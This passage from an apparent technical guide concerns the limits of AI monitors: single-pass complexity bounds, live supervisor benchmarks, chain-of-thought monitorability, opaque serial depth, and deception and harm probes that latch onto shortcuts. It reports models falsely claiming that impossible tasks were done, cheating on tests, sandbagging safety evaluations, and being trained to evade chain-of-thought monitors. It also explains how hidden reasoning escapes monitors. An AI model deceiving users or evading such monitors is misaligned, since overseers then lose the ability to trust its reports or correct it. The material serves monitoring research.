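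| Some problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰ | conjectured |

The conjecture about the five files is equivalent to saying that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) listed it as open in September 2026. Most researchers believe it, but such beliefs can be wrong. Many results rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported. A month later, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) described a proof that separates two complexity classes, but those classes concern polynomials, not the circuits discussed here.

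The result about odd and even numbers does not depend on a conjecture. If each command in a log toggles a safety setting, the final state depends on whether the number of commands is odd or even. For a one-pass monitor with fixed precision, the best possible accuracy at identifying that state falls towards 50% as the log gets longer.

All these theorems describe a fixed model whose input grows without limit. Real context windows are finite, and a model with enough layers could handle every log that fits. A developer can therefore use the theorems to identify which tasks may be a problem, but not to predict the input length at which a particular monitor will start to fail.

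### Answering at once and reasoning first

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so 500 tokens of reasoning give it 500 passes in a row. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of reasoning steps can grow as a power of the input length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains within TC⁰, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. In theory, then, writing a one-line rationale for a very long log adds little to what a monitor can compute.

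He and colleagues tested the difference on a task as hard as the one with five files. The model has to follow a series of rotations of an object and name its final orientation. There are 60 possible orientations, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to answer without notes could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

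Some failures in these experiments had causes other than the model's architecture. On a different set of 60 moves, which a single pass can follow in theory, models without notes were right only 25% of the time after 128 moves, because they hadn't learned the method in training. The researchers also gave the original task in words to the openly available Qwen3 models from 2025. Without reasoning, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. They did just as badly on sets of moves that lie within TC⁰, so the limit on depth can't explain the failures. With reasoning, the largest model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. A developer can't assume that a monitor will reason correctly just because it has room to reason.

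Reward models and classifiers with a scoring head answer in a single pass. A general-purpose model also does this if its instructions ask for the verdict first, because an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. Making the monitor fill in a fixed form before it answers doesn't help either, since the extra tokens carry no intermediate results.

A one-pass monitor can check a long calculation that somebody has written out. It compares each line with the one before, all in parallel, and accepts the calculation if every line is correct. He and his colleagues apply this to *process reward models*, which grade the steps of a model's reasoning. If the calculation skips from the question to the answer, the grader has to work out the missing steps itself. In the file example, the developer could make the system record the position of the database after every swap, which may take less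 computation than having a monitor reconstruct it.

### How much reasoning a monitor needs

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five language models as live supervisors of AI agents. The agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and recalling products. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor read the run so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. To score a replacement, a program restored the system to its state before the action, then let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The score is the difference in success rates, minus 5 points for each intervention.

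Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The last column counts every intervention as a flag, and its figures are derived from the two columns before it.

| Supervisor | Net score | Tokens written per decision | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 5,906 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 94% |
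| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 8,660 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 1,732 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 1,766 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 1,008 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 94% |

The two highest-scoring supervisors also reasoned far more than the others. This is weak evidence that reasoning caused their higher scores, because the five supervisors differ in many other ways and the 95% intervals extend about nine points either side of each score. Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically significant. The supervisors that reasoned most made better corrections, but the last column shows that they were no better at detection, so the ranking may not carry over to a monitor that only has to raise a flag.

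Changing one model's reasoning budget is a fairer test. Canale and Soulis did this in a related task, where the model reads a complete failed run and proposes one correction. Raising Claude Haiku 5.5 from about 3,900 to 47,600 reasoning tokens improved its score by 15.2 points (p = 0.011). Raising GPT-6.1 Sol from about 280 to 3,400 improved its score by 4.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The right budget therefore has to be found separately for each monitor.

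A monitor that reasons at greater length can also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. In the same task, 14 of 806 attempts produced no answer because the reasoning had used up the limit of 64,000 tokens. Seven of them came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which would have scored 53.1 instead of 47.1 if only its finished answers had counted. A developer has to decide in advance whether to block or allow an action when the monitor gives no verdict.

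GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failed runs (+45.2) but was the weakest live supervisor (+30.6 on the same runs, before the penalty for interrupting). When it explained a run, it had the full transcript and the information that the run had failed. As a supervisor, it often stepped in early and told the agent to read something, which did not prevent the agent from repeating its mistake later. Tests on finished transcripts may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a live monitor.

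Cryptographic hardness results limit any filter that has much less computing power than the model it watches.

### Context, background knowledge and instructions

Even a well-designed monitor can have an input failure if the log is longer than its context window. A window of 256,000 tokens, for example, would cut off over 70% of the text in the prompts of more than 900,000 tokens that Kramár and colleagues used in their tests. The developer can check for this by planting a distinctive sentence at the beginning, middle and end of the longest log the system allows, and having a program look for all three in the text that reaches the monitor. If all three arrive but the monitor can't answer questions about them, it is receiving the input but failing to use it. The same check should cover attachments. Two of the models that Canale and Soulis tested accept only text, so they received a placeholder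 instead of each image.

A monitor that lacks background knowledge fails in a way that looks much the same from outside. In the simulated shop, the correct refund can depend on a memo that changes the promised delivery dates. If the agent never opens the memo, its contents never appear in the transcript, and a supervisor can't work out the right amount however long it reasons. The supervisor can still have the agent open the memo. In the task with complete failed runs, replacements that made an agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41 points on average. A monitor that can only flag needs the memo in its own prompt. One way to find such gaps is to ask the monitor about the relevant policies without showing it a transcript.

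The instructions should also state the comparison the monitor has to make, since an explicit rule closed much of the gap in Xu's experiments. A small gain from rewording the prompt may be noise, so it should be confirmed with repeated tests. Rewording changed GPT-6 Luna's score on failed runs by 6.5 points, but repeating the original prompt changed it by 3.5, and neither difference was statistically significant.

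### What a chain of thought can show its reader

The limit on a single pass applies to the monitored model too. If a task needs more sequential steps than the model's layers provide, the model has to write intermediate results into its chain of thought, where a monitor may find them. This is the main theoretical reason to expect chains of thought to be informative. But the theorems don't require those results to be readable by people, and they don't apply to misconduct that takes little thought.

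There is a further gap between a chain that matters and a chain that helps the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that a chain can improve a monitor's accuracy only if it carries information about the model's output, but that this isn't enough. For any label that depends only on the prompt and the output,

I(output; chain) = I(label; chain) + I(output; chain | label)

where I is mutual information and every term is calculated for a given prompt. Suppose a model writes a program in Python or JavaScript and either solves the problem or cheats on the tests, with all four combinations equally likely. A chain that discusses only the choice of language carries one bit of information about the output. All of it belongs to the last term, and the chain reveals nothing about cheating.

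*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, presents tests of how much monitors can detect in practice. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the text. For example, a monitor that can't process French can't use an accurate chain of thought written in French. The paper's score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it passes. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

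They use three kinds of test:

- *Intervention tests* change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process tests* use problems with a few known solution methods and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the chain behind a correct answer.
- *Outcome tests* use behaviour that can be established from the result. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated.

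Intervention tests have to account for how often a model would give the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model guesses among four options when it has no hint, and when it has one, follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It gives the hinted answer in 25% of cases without the hint and 80% + 5% = 85% with it. We can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, but we can infer from the rates that it caused at least 71% of the hinted answers given with the hint, since (85 − 25)/85 ≈ 0.71. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share.

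Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and final answers, and those that read everything generally did best. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor. Giving a weak monitor more computing time also helped, especially when it could read the chain. The models studied date from 2025, so the scores themselves may not hold for current ones.

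The clearest failures came from tasks made impossible by a broken tool or missing information. Some models told the user that the work was done. A lie like that needs no planning, so it did not have to appear in the chain of thought. To catch this, a monitor should compare the claim with the tool results instead of searching the chain of thought for an admission.

Some facts about a model's reasoning are hard to get from any text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether monitors could tell if a hint had caused a model's answer when the model gave no chain of thought. The transcript shows the hint and the answer, but not whether the hint caused the answer. A linear probe recovered this information from the activations, but language models that read automatically written English descriptions of the same activations recovered little of it.

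### When the architecture changes

The argument that long reasoning has to appear in text holds only while a model has no other way to do it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring how far a design departs from this condition by its *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. They count elementary operations with at most two inputs, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits on this depth of between 4,490 and 11,662 at the longest context each model accepts.

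| Design | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | with the logarithm of the text length |
| Recurrent layers, which pass activations from token to token | in proportion to the text length |
| Chain of thought made of activation vectors instead of words | roughly in proportion to the number of reasoning steps |
| Memory that stores activations between sessions | without limit |

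The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and refines them over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between those steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. Depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design permits, which may be more than a trained model actually does.

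In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to report opaque serial depth for all models, including unreleased prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a working definition for these reports, based on the depth between points of natural language. Redwood also wants companies to publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and to let outside experts check their evidence.

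That evidence would include stress tests in which a model tries to complete a forbidden side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. The testers would start with a simple prompt, search for better prompts, and then train the model to evade the monitor. Redwood Research warns that measuring opaque serial depth alone can miss some changes. Agents that exchange parts of their stored activations could communicate in a form the monitor can't read, while their opaque serial depth hardly rises.

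## Measuring the best score a monitor design could reach

Theorems can rule out a monitor design, but they rarely give the best score that a workable design could reach on a company's own traffic. A developer can estimate that score by training the design as well as possible and testing it on new cases. Suppose a linear probe scores 70% after training on 2,000 labelled chats. If the same design reaches only 72% with 50,000 labels and many training runs, its builders have little to gain from collecting more data.

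### A ladder of designs

The experiment keeps the input fixed and makes the monitor gradually more powerful:

1. Record exactly what the deployed monitor would receive, and label a large sample of the traffic it will see. Put related cases, such as rewordings of one scenario, all in the training data or all in the test data.
2. Train a linear probe, then a degree-2 probe, then a small neural network, and finally a large model with all its weights adjustable.
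3. Train each design from several random starting points, and use separate validation data to pick the best run.
4. Repeat the training with half the data. If the full data give a clearly better score, the ceiling is probably higher still.
5. Score each chosen monitor once, on test cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

For a monitor that reads text, the large model is a fine-tuned language model. For a probe that receives every token's activations, the large model can be a copy of the monitored model's later layers, which already take those activations as input.

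The table uses invented balanced accuracies to show how a developer might read the results.

| Linear | Degree 2 | Small network | Large model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% | A weighted sum is nearly enough, so the cheapest probe will do |
| 71% | 92% | 93% | 94% | The rule needs a product, which the linear probe can't express |
| 52% | 53% | 55% | 90% | The input contains the answer, but extracting it takes more computation |
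| 88% | 79% | 74% | 91% | The two middle designs overfit and need more data or fewer weights |
| 51% | 50% | 52% | 51% | The input lacks the answer, or every training run failed |

A degree-2 probe's ceiling can't be below a linear probe's, so the drop in the fourth row is a training failure. Apart from test noise, each score is a lower limit on its design's ceiling, and the best score in each row is a lower limit on the highest score any monitor with that input could reach.

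### Fitting the test labels on purpose

A more extreme experiment fits the design directly to the test labels. If it still can't reproduce the right answers, training without those labels won't produce them either. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) does this for search systems that turn each document and query into a vector, called an *embedding*. These systems score a document by multiplying the matching entries of its vector and the query's vector and adding up the products, then return the documents with the highest scores. The query's vector therefore acts like the weights of a linear probe applied to the document vectors.

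They first prove a limit on what such a system can do. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and d entries. Suppose also that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ above all the others. The number γ is called the *margin*. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. To see why, take the queries for two different sets. Each set has a document that the other lacks, and the two queries rank these documents in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ. This forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the query vectors don't overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more queries than that.

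With 100 documents, sets of two and a margin of 0.1, there are 4,950 possible sets, so d must be at least ln 4,950 / ln 11 = 3.55, which rounds up to 4 dimensions. For sets of 100 from a million documents and the same margin, the formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues then gave each document and query its own freely adjustable vector and had an optimiser fit the vectors to the test labels, without using any text or neural network. Each query had two correct documents, and they added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every query right. It needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, over four times the theoretical minimum. A cubic curve closely fitted the points where the optimiser failed and, extended far beyond the data, put the limit for 1,024 dimensions at about 4 million documents. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings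 in use are too small for web search.

### Was it the design or the optimiser?

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They cite a 1985 theorem by which 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k documents, however many documents there are in total, so five are enough for sets of two. They also repeated the free-vector experiment with up to 240 documents. When they used the same kind of *loss* (the quantity that training minimises) as Weller and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed again rose with the number of documents. With a different loss, the optimiser succeeded in close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents.

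The successful loss treats every pair of a query and a document as a separate yes-or-no question. The other loss, InfoNCE, divides a fixed total among the documents, so a larger share for one leaves less for the rest. The version that Bangachev and colleagues analyse can penalise a correct solution heavily because one of the two relevant documents scores higher than the other. Weller and colleagues' slightly different formula can come close to zero when only one of the two relevant documents scores high. Neither version directly measures whether both relevant documents score above all the others. The breakdown points therefore reflect the loss and the optimiser, and are very little evidence of how many dimensions the task needs.

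Five dimensions would still be a poor choice in practice. For 100 documents, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee with five dimensions is about 4 in 10 billion, so rounding the numbers could change the results. They also prove that nearly the largest possible margin can be reached with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. Doubling the number of documents then adds a fixed number of dimensions, whereas on the cubic curve it would eventually multiply the number needed by about 1.26.

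Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the best retrieval score that real document embeddings allow. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched for a vector for each query that would rank its relevant documents first. This amounts to finding a separating hyperplane, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, the document vectors allowed a *recall* (the share of relevant documents found) of at least 95%, but the trained networks that turn queries into vectors rarely exceeded 50% on new queries.

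On a benchmark of complex questions, one such network had an average recall of 0.982 on its training queries and 0.245 on new ones. The document vectors made it possible to retrieve the right answers, and the network could fit the training examples, but it didn't generalize. The direct search can't reveal this problem because it chooses each query's vector separately instead of computing it from the query's text.

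### Monitors that compare embeddings

A monitor could use the same method by representing each rule and each transcript as a vector, then flagging a transcript for the rules whose vectors score highest against its own. The transcript corresponds to the query and the rules to the documents. If there are 100 rules and a transcript may break any two of them, about a thousand dimensions are more than enough, so a poor score is unlikely to come from having too few. The developer can search for the best possible vector for each transcript, as Wikum and colleagues did for queries. If such vectors exist but the monitor fails on new transcripts, the network that produces the vectors needs improvement.

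A design that reduces each text to a single vector before comparing them may also be unsuited to the task. Weller and colleagues built a test set of simple questions, such as who likes apples, each with two documents that contain correct answers. In a version with 46 documents, the best embedding model's top two results included fewer than 60% of the correct documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and questions together, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. On the full set of 50,000 documents, Wikum and colleagues trained a design that keeps a vector for each token and compares the texts token by token. It had a recall of 0.998 on new questions, while a larger model with one vector per text had 0.068.

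### Information that a particular monitor can use

A ladder's scores show how much each design can get out of the same input. The *usable information* of Xu and colleagues measures this in bits. If a predictor gives the correct label a probability p, its cost is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.32 bits at 80% and 0 at 100%. Let V be the set of predictors that the design allows. Then

usable information = lowest average cost without the input − lowest average cost with it

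where both minimums are over the predictors in V. If half the labels are violations, the first cost is 1 bit. A probe that always gave the correct label 80% would bring the second down to 0.32 bits, so the usable information would be at least 0.68 bits.

Policy mismatch, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, shows how much the best score depends on V. Suppose the input includes whether the request is harmful and whether the model refused, and all four combinations are equally common.

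| Predictors allowed | Lowest average cost with the input | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, converted to a probability | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, with the product of the two inputs added | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Any function at all | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row is ordinary Shannon information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues use intercepted coded messages to illustrate how this differs from usable information. The messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them, but almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code.

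Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate from N examples. This limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for richer sets of predictors, so the more powerful designs on the ladder need more data. Any statement about how much usable information an input contains should name the predictors. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two sets of activations can look different to a rigid observer and equivalent to a more flexible one.

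### How strong a probe should be

Language model researchers disagree about whether a powerful probe is a good measuring instrument. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that such a probe may learn the task by itself. They trained probes to tell from an early language model's activations whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they made a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random type that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words.

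| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity* and recommend probes with high selectivity. The big network's 0.1-point advantage on the real labels may come from its greater ability to memorise.

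*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for always using the most accurate probe. A probe's average loss over the whole population of cases is at least the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known. Every probe therefore gives a lower limit on the information the activations contain about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest limit. On this view, using a deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse, and learning the task is no different from finding the information. But since activations contain no more information than the text, the paper also calls for a definition of how easy the information is to extract.

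*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending labels in as few bits as possible. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a small first block of labels without using a probe. They both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to shorten the next one, since a label to which the probe assigned a high probability takes few bits to send. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with the next block.

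In an invented example with 800 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.5 bits each, the following 200 take 0.3 and the last 400 take 0.2. The total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. Labels assigned by coin flips would take about 800. A small total means the probe learned the rule from few examples.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's two sets of labels, using a network with two hidden layers:

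| Layer of the language model | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels had a much shorter description.

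The strongest probe is the right choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a monitor could work, provided it is scored on fresh cases. The auditor cares whether the alarm is correct, regardless of whether the monitored model or the probe worked out the answer. If the auditor wants to know whether a particular low-compute design is good enough, the best score that design can reach matters instead. Selectivity matters more to a researcher who wants to make a claim about what the model represents.

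Control tasks can still help the auditor check whether the test data overlaps with the training data. Memorising words worked in Hewitt and Liang's experiment because the same words appeared in training and testing. An auditor can give each scenario a random label, shared by all its rewordings, and train the probe on these labels. If the probe predicts them well above chance on the test cases, the same scenarios are probably in both the training and test sets. Description length is most useful when labels are scarce, since it favours designs that learn quickly.

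### What a success or a failure shows

If a probe reliably separates violations from clean cases in fresh data, its input contains something that distinguishes them, though the probe may be relying on a shortcut. A failure shows much less. Mahran proves that if a probe gives two situations different outputs, the model's activations must differ, but if it gives them the same output, the activations may or may not be the same. A failure therefore proves that the activations don't differ only if the probe preserves all the information in them.

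Even a design that can express the rule may fail in every training run. Wikum and colleagues construct a task in which each part of the answer depends on whether the query contains an odd or an even number of keywords from a hidden list. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the answer perfectly. But they prove that if a learner uses only averages over the training data, the number of averages it needs grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary, because nearly every average looks the same as it would with random labels. The result also applies to the gradient descent that developers normally use, under certain conditions on numerical precision and batch size.

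A program that treats each example as an equation can solve the same task easily. For a vocabulary of 100 keywords, 200 examples are almost certainly enough to recover the hidden lists. The task is artificial, as Wikum and colleagues say, but it shows that every design on a ladder could score no better than chance even though the input contains the answer and the network could compute it.

A developer can take several steps to make a failure more informative:

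- Look at the score on the training data. If a design fits its training labels but fails on fresh cases, it has too little data or has found no general rule. If it can't fit them, either its form or the optimiser is at fault. For a linear probe, linear programming can settle which.
- Change the loss and the optimiser, since a change of loss was enough to overturn the result on embeddings.
- Relabel the same inputs by a known rule of similar difficulty, such as an XOR of two features that a probe can already read. If the training can't find that rule either, its failure on the real target means little.

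If the designs still fail after these steps, the developer has good reason to suspect the input, but only an indistinguishable pair proves that no monitor with that input can be perfect.

### How many test cases it takes

Suppose a developer wants to show that a design's ceiling is above 0.90, and the trained monitor's true balanced accuracy is 0.95. Let the violations and clean cases be equally numerous, with the same error rate on both. For a 2.5% risk of a false claim and an 80% chance of success, the number of test cases is about

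n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 238

or 119 of each kind. If clean cases are practically unlimited, roughly 60 violations are enough, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the violations. Telling 0.94 from 0.95 would take about 4,200 cases in total. These figures assume independent cases, and ten rewordings of one scenario may be worth little more than one.

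The calculation can only show that a proposed ceiling is too low. A score well above 0.90 rules out a ceiling of 0.90, but a score of 0.90 doesn't rule out a ceiling of 0.95, however large the test set, because better training might have raised the score.

A developer who tests two designs on separate cases needs about 435 cases per design to distinguish a true score of 0.90 from one of 0.95. Testing both designs on the same cases takes fewer, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the better design alone is right on 6% of the cases and the other alone is right on 1%, about 220 shared cases are enough.

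## Telling the property from features that go along with it

A probe can score well on new cases and still detect the wrong thing. If the training data contains a *shortcut*, a feature that merely accompanies deception, test cases from the same source usually contain it too.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two kinds of data. In the first, the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The second is simple role-play in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

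They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. The 1% rate applies only to chats unrelated to deception, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest model in a tense situation.

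### Truth, obedience and role-play

As with Bajwa and Poesio's prompts, a probe can fit the instruction data by detecting either a dishonest intention or the instruction itself. To find out what such probes learn, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt these two and several others on the same 70B model in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They had the model answer questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once as "a staunch conspiracy theorist" or one of 14 other characters with false beliefs.

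Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but the system prompt alone was enough to do that. So the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and required the answer in square brackets, then compared the probe's scores for "(13)" and "[11]". Here the true answer breaks the instruction and the false one obeys it. These are the AUROCs:

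| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer disobeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question about lying (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
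| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The middle column has another possible interpretation. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant believes. If belief depends on context, as Hollinsworth and colleagues hold, a model playing a conspiracy theorist may not be lying, and a probe that doesn't flag it may be right. But the model plays no character in the sums, and the first four probes still usually gave the correct answer a higher dishonesty score than the incorrect one. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which goes along with dishonesty in a model trained to be honest.

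In Cundy and Gleave's data, both replies have the same system prompt, which removes one shortcut but leaves the other. The probe in the last row is also linear. Its training data included questions with an order to answer wrongly, along with both the false answer that obeys the order and the true answer that disobeys it. Its perfect score on the sums is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the data for that purpose. Its score of 0.98 with the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained none of them. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe with the follow-up question scored almost perfectly on the sums and on two similar tests, but only 0.17 with the characters.

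*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured how much different choices affected their scores. The wording of the honest and dishonest prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The paper concludes that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements, but the figures would be much the same if the probes captured the effect of a particular instruction. With the default prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on cases where a model under pressure contradicts facts it has learned, so it usually scored those lies lower than honest replies.

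### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Probes for harmful requests face a similar problem, because harmful requests tend to be about dangerous topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used 450 matched pairs of requests to separate harmfulness from topic. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help spreading a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it.

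Schwarz trained a probe for each of five open models, using 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. The probe's weights were the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests and kept it fixed. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs. The last column shows results for XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

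| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, twins | Harmful twins flagged | Harmless twins flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

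The Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests among the twins. A developer who had checked false alarms only on XSTest would have expected it to block almost none.

The probes detected some of the difference, scoring the harmful request higher than its twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor needs one threshold for all topics. If harmful requests on three topics score 9, 6 and 3, and their twins score 8, 5 and 2, every pair is in the right order, but no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above 67%, because scores differ more between topics than within a pair. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the balanced accuracy was still only 67% to 77%.

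For three of the models, Schwarz then trained new probes on the twins and tested them on pairs they hadn't seen. Their AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995. Some of these probes were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums, so a linear probe could express the rule, but training on the broad data had not found the right weights. More flexible probes trained on the same broad data failed too. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

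This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the original probes took the maximum of each activation entry over all the tokens, while the successful ones used only the last token of the request, at a different layer. Part of the gain may come from the change in tokens and layer rather than from the labels. Second, the pairs evidently still differ in vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words also reached 0.955 after training on the twins, and adding activations to it brought no measurable improvement. The successful probes may have replaced a shortcut based on topic with one based on wording, although they kept an AUROC of at least 0.93 on two other sets of pairs.

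### Removing keywords and changing the style

To test whether linear probes for malicious intent rely on wording, *The Illusion of Intent* deleted the words that best predicted the label. On several models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

If deleting the keywords had left the probe with no useful information, its AUROC would have been about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the malicious prompt below the harmless one in more than nine comparisons out of ten, and that reversing its sign would give an AUROC above 0.90. For example, a probe might add 5 for an attack word and subtract 1 for each technical detail. A malicious prompt with one attack word and two details scores 3, and a harmless prompt with neither scores 0. Without the attack word, the malicious prompt scores −2 and ranks below the harmless one. The remaining text still differs between the two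 classes, but the probe weights that difference in the wrong direction. A developer can't fix this by reversing the sign, because the probe ranks prompts correctly when the keywords are present.

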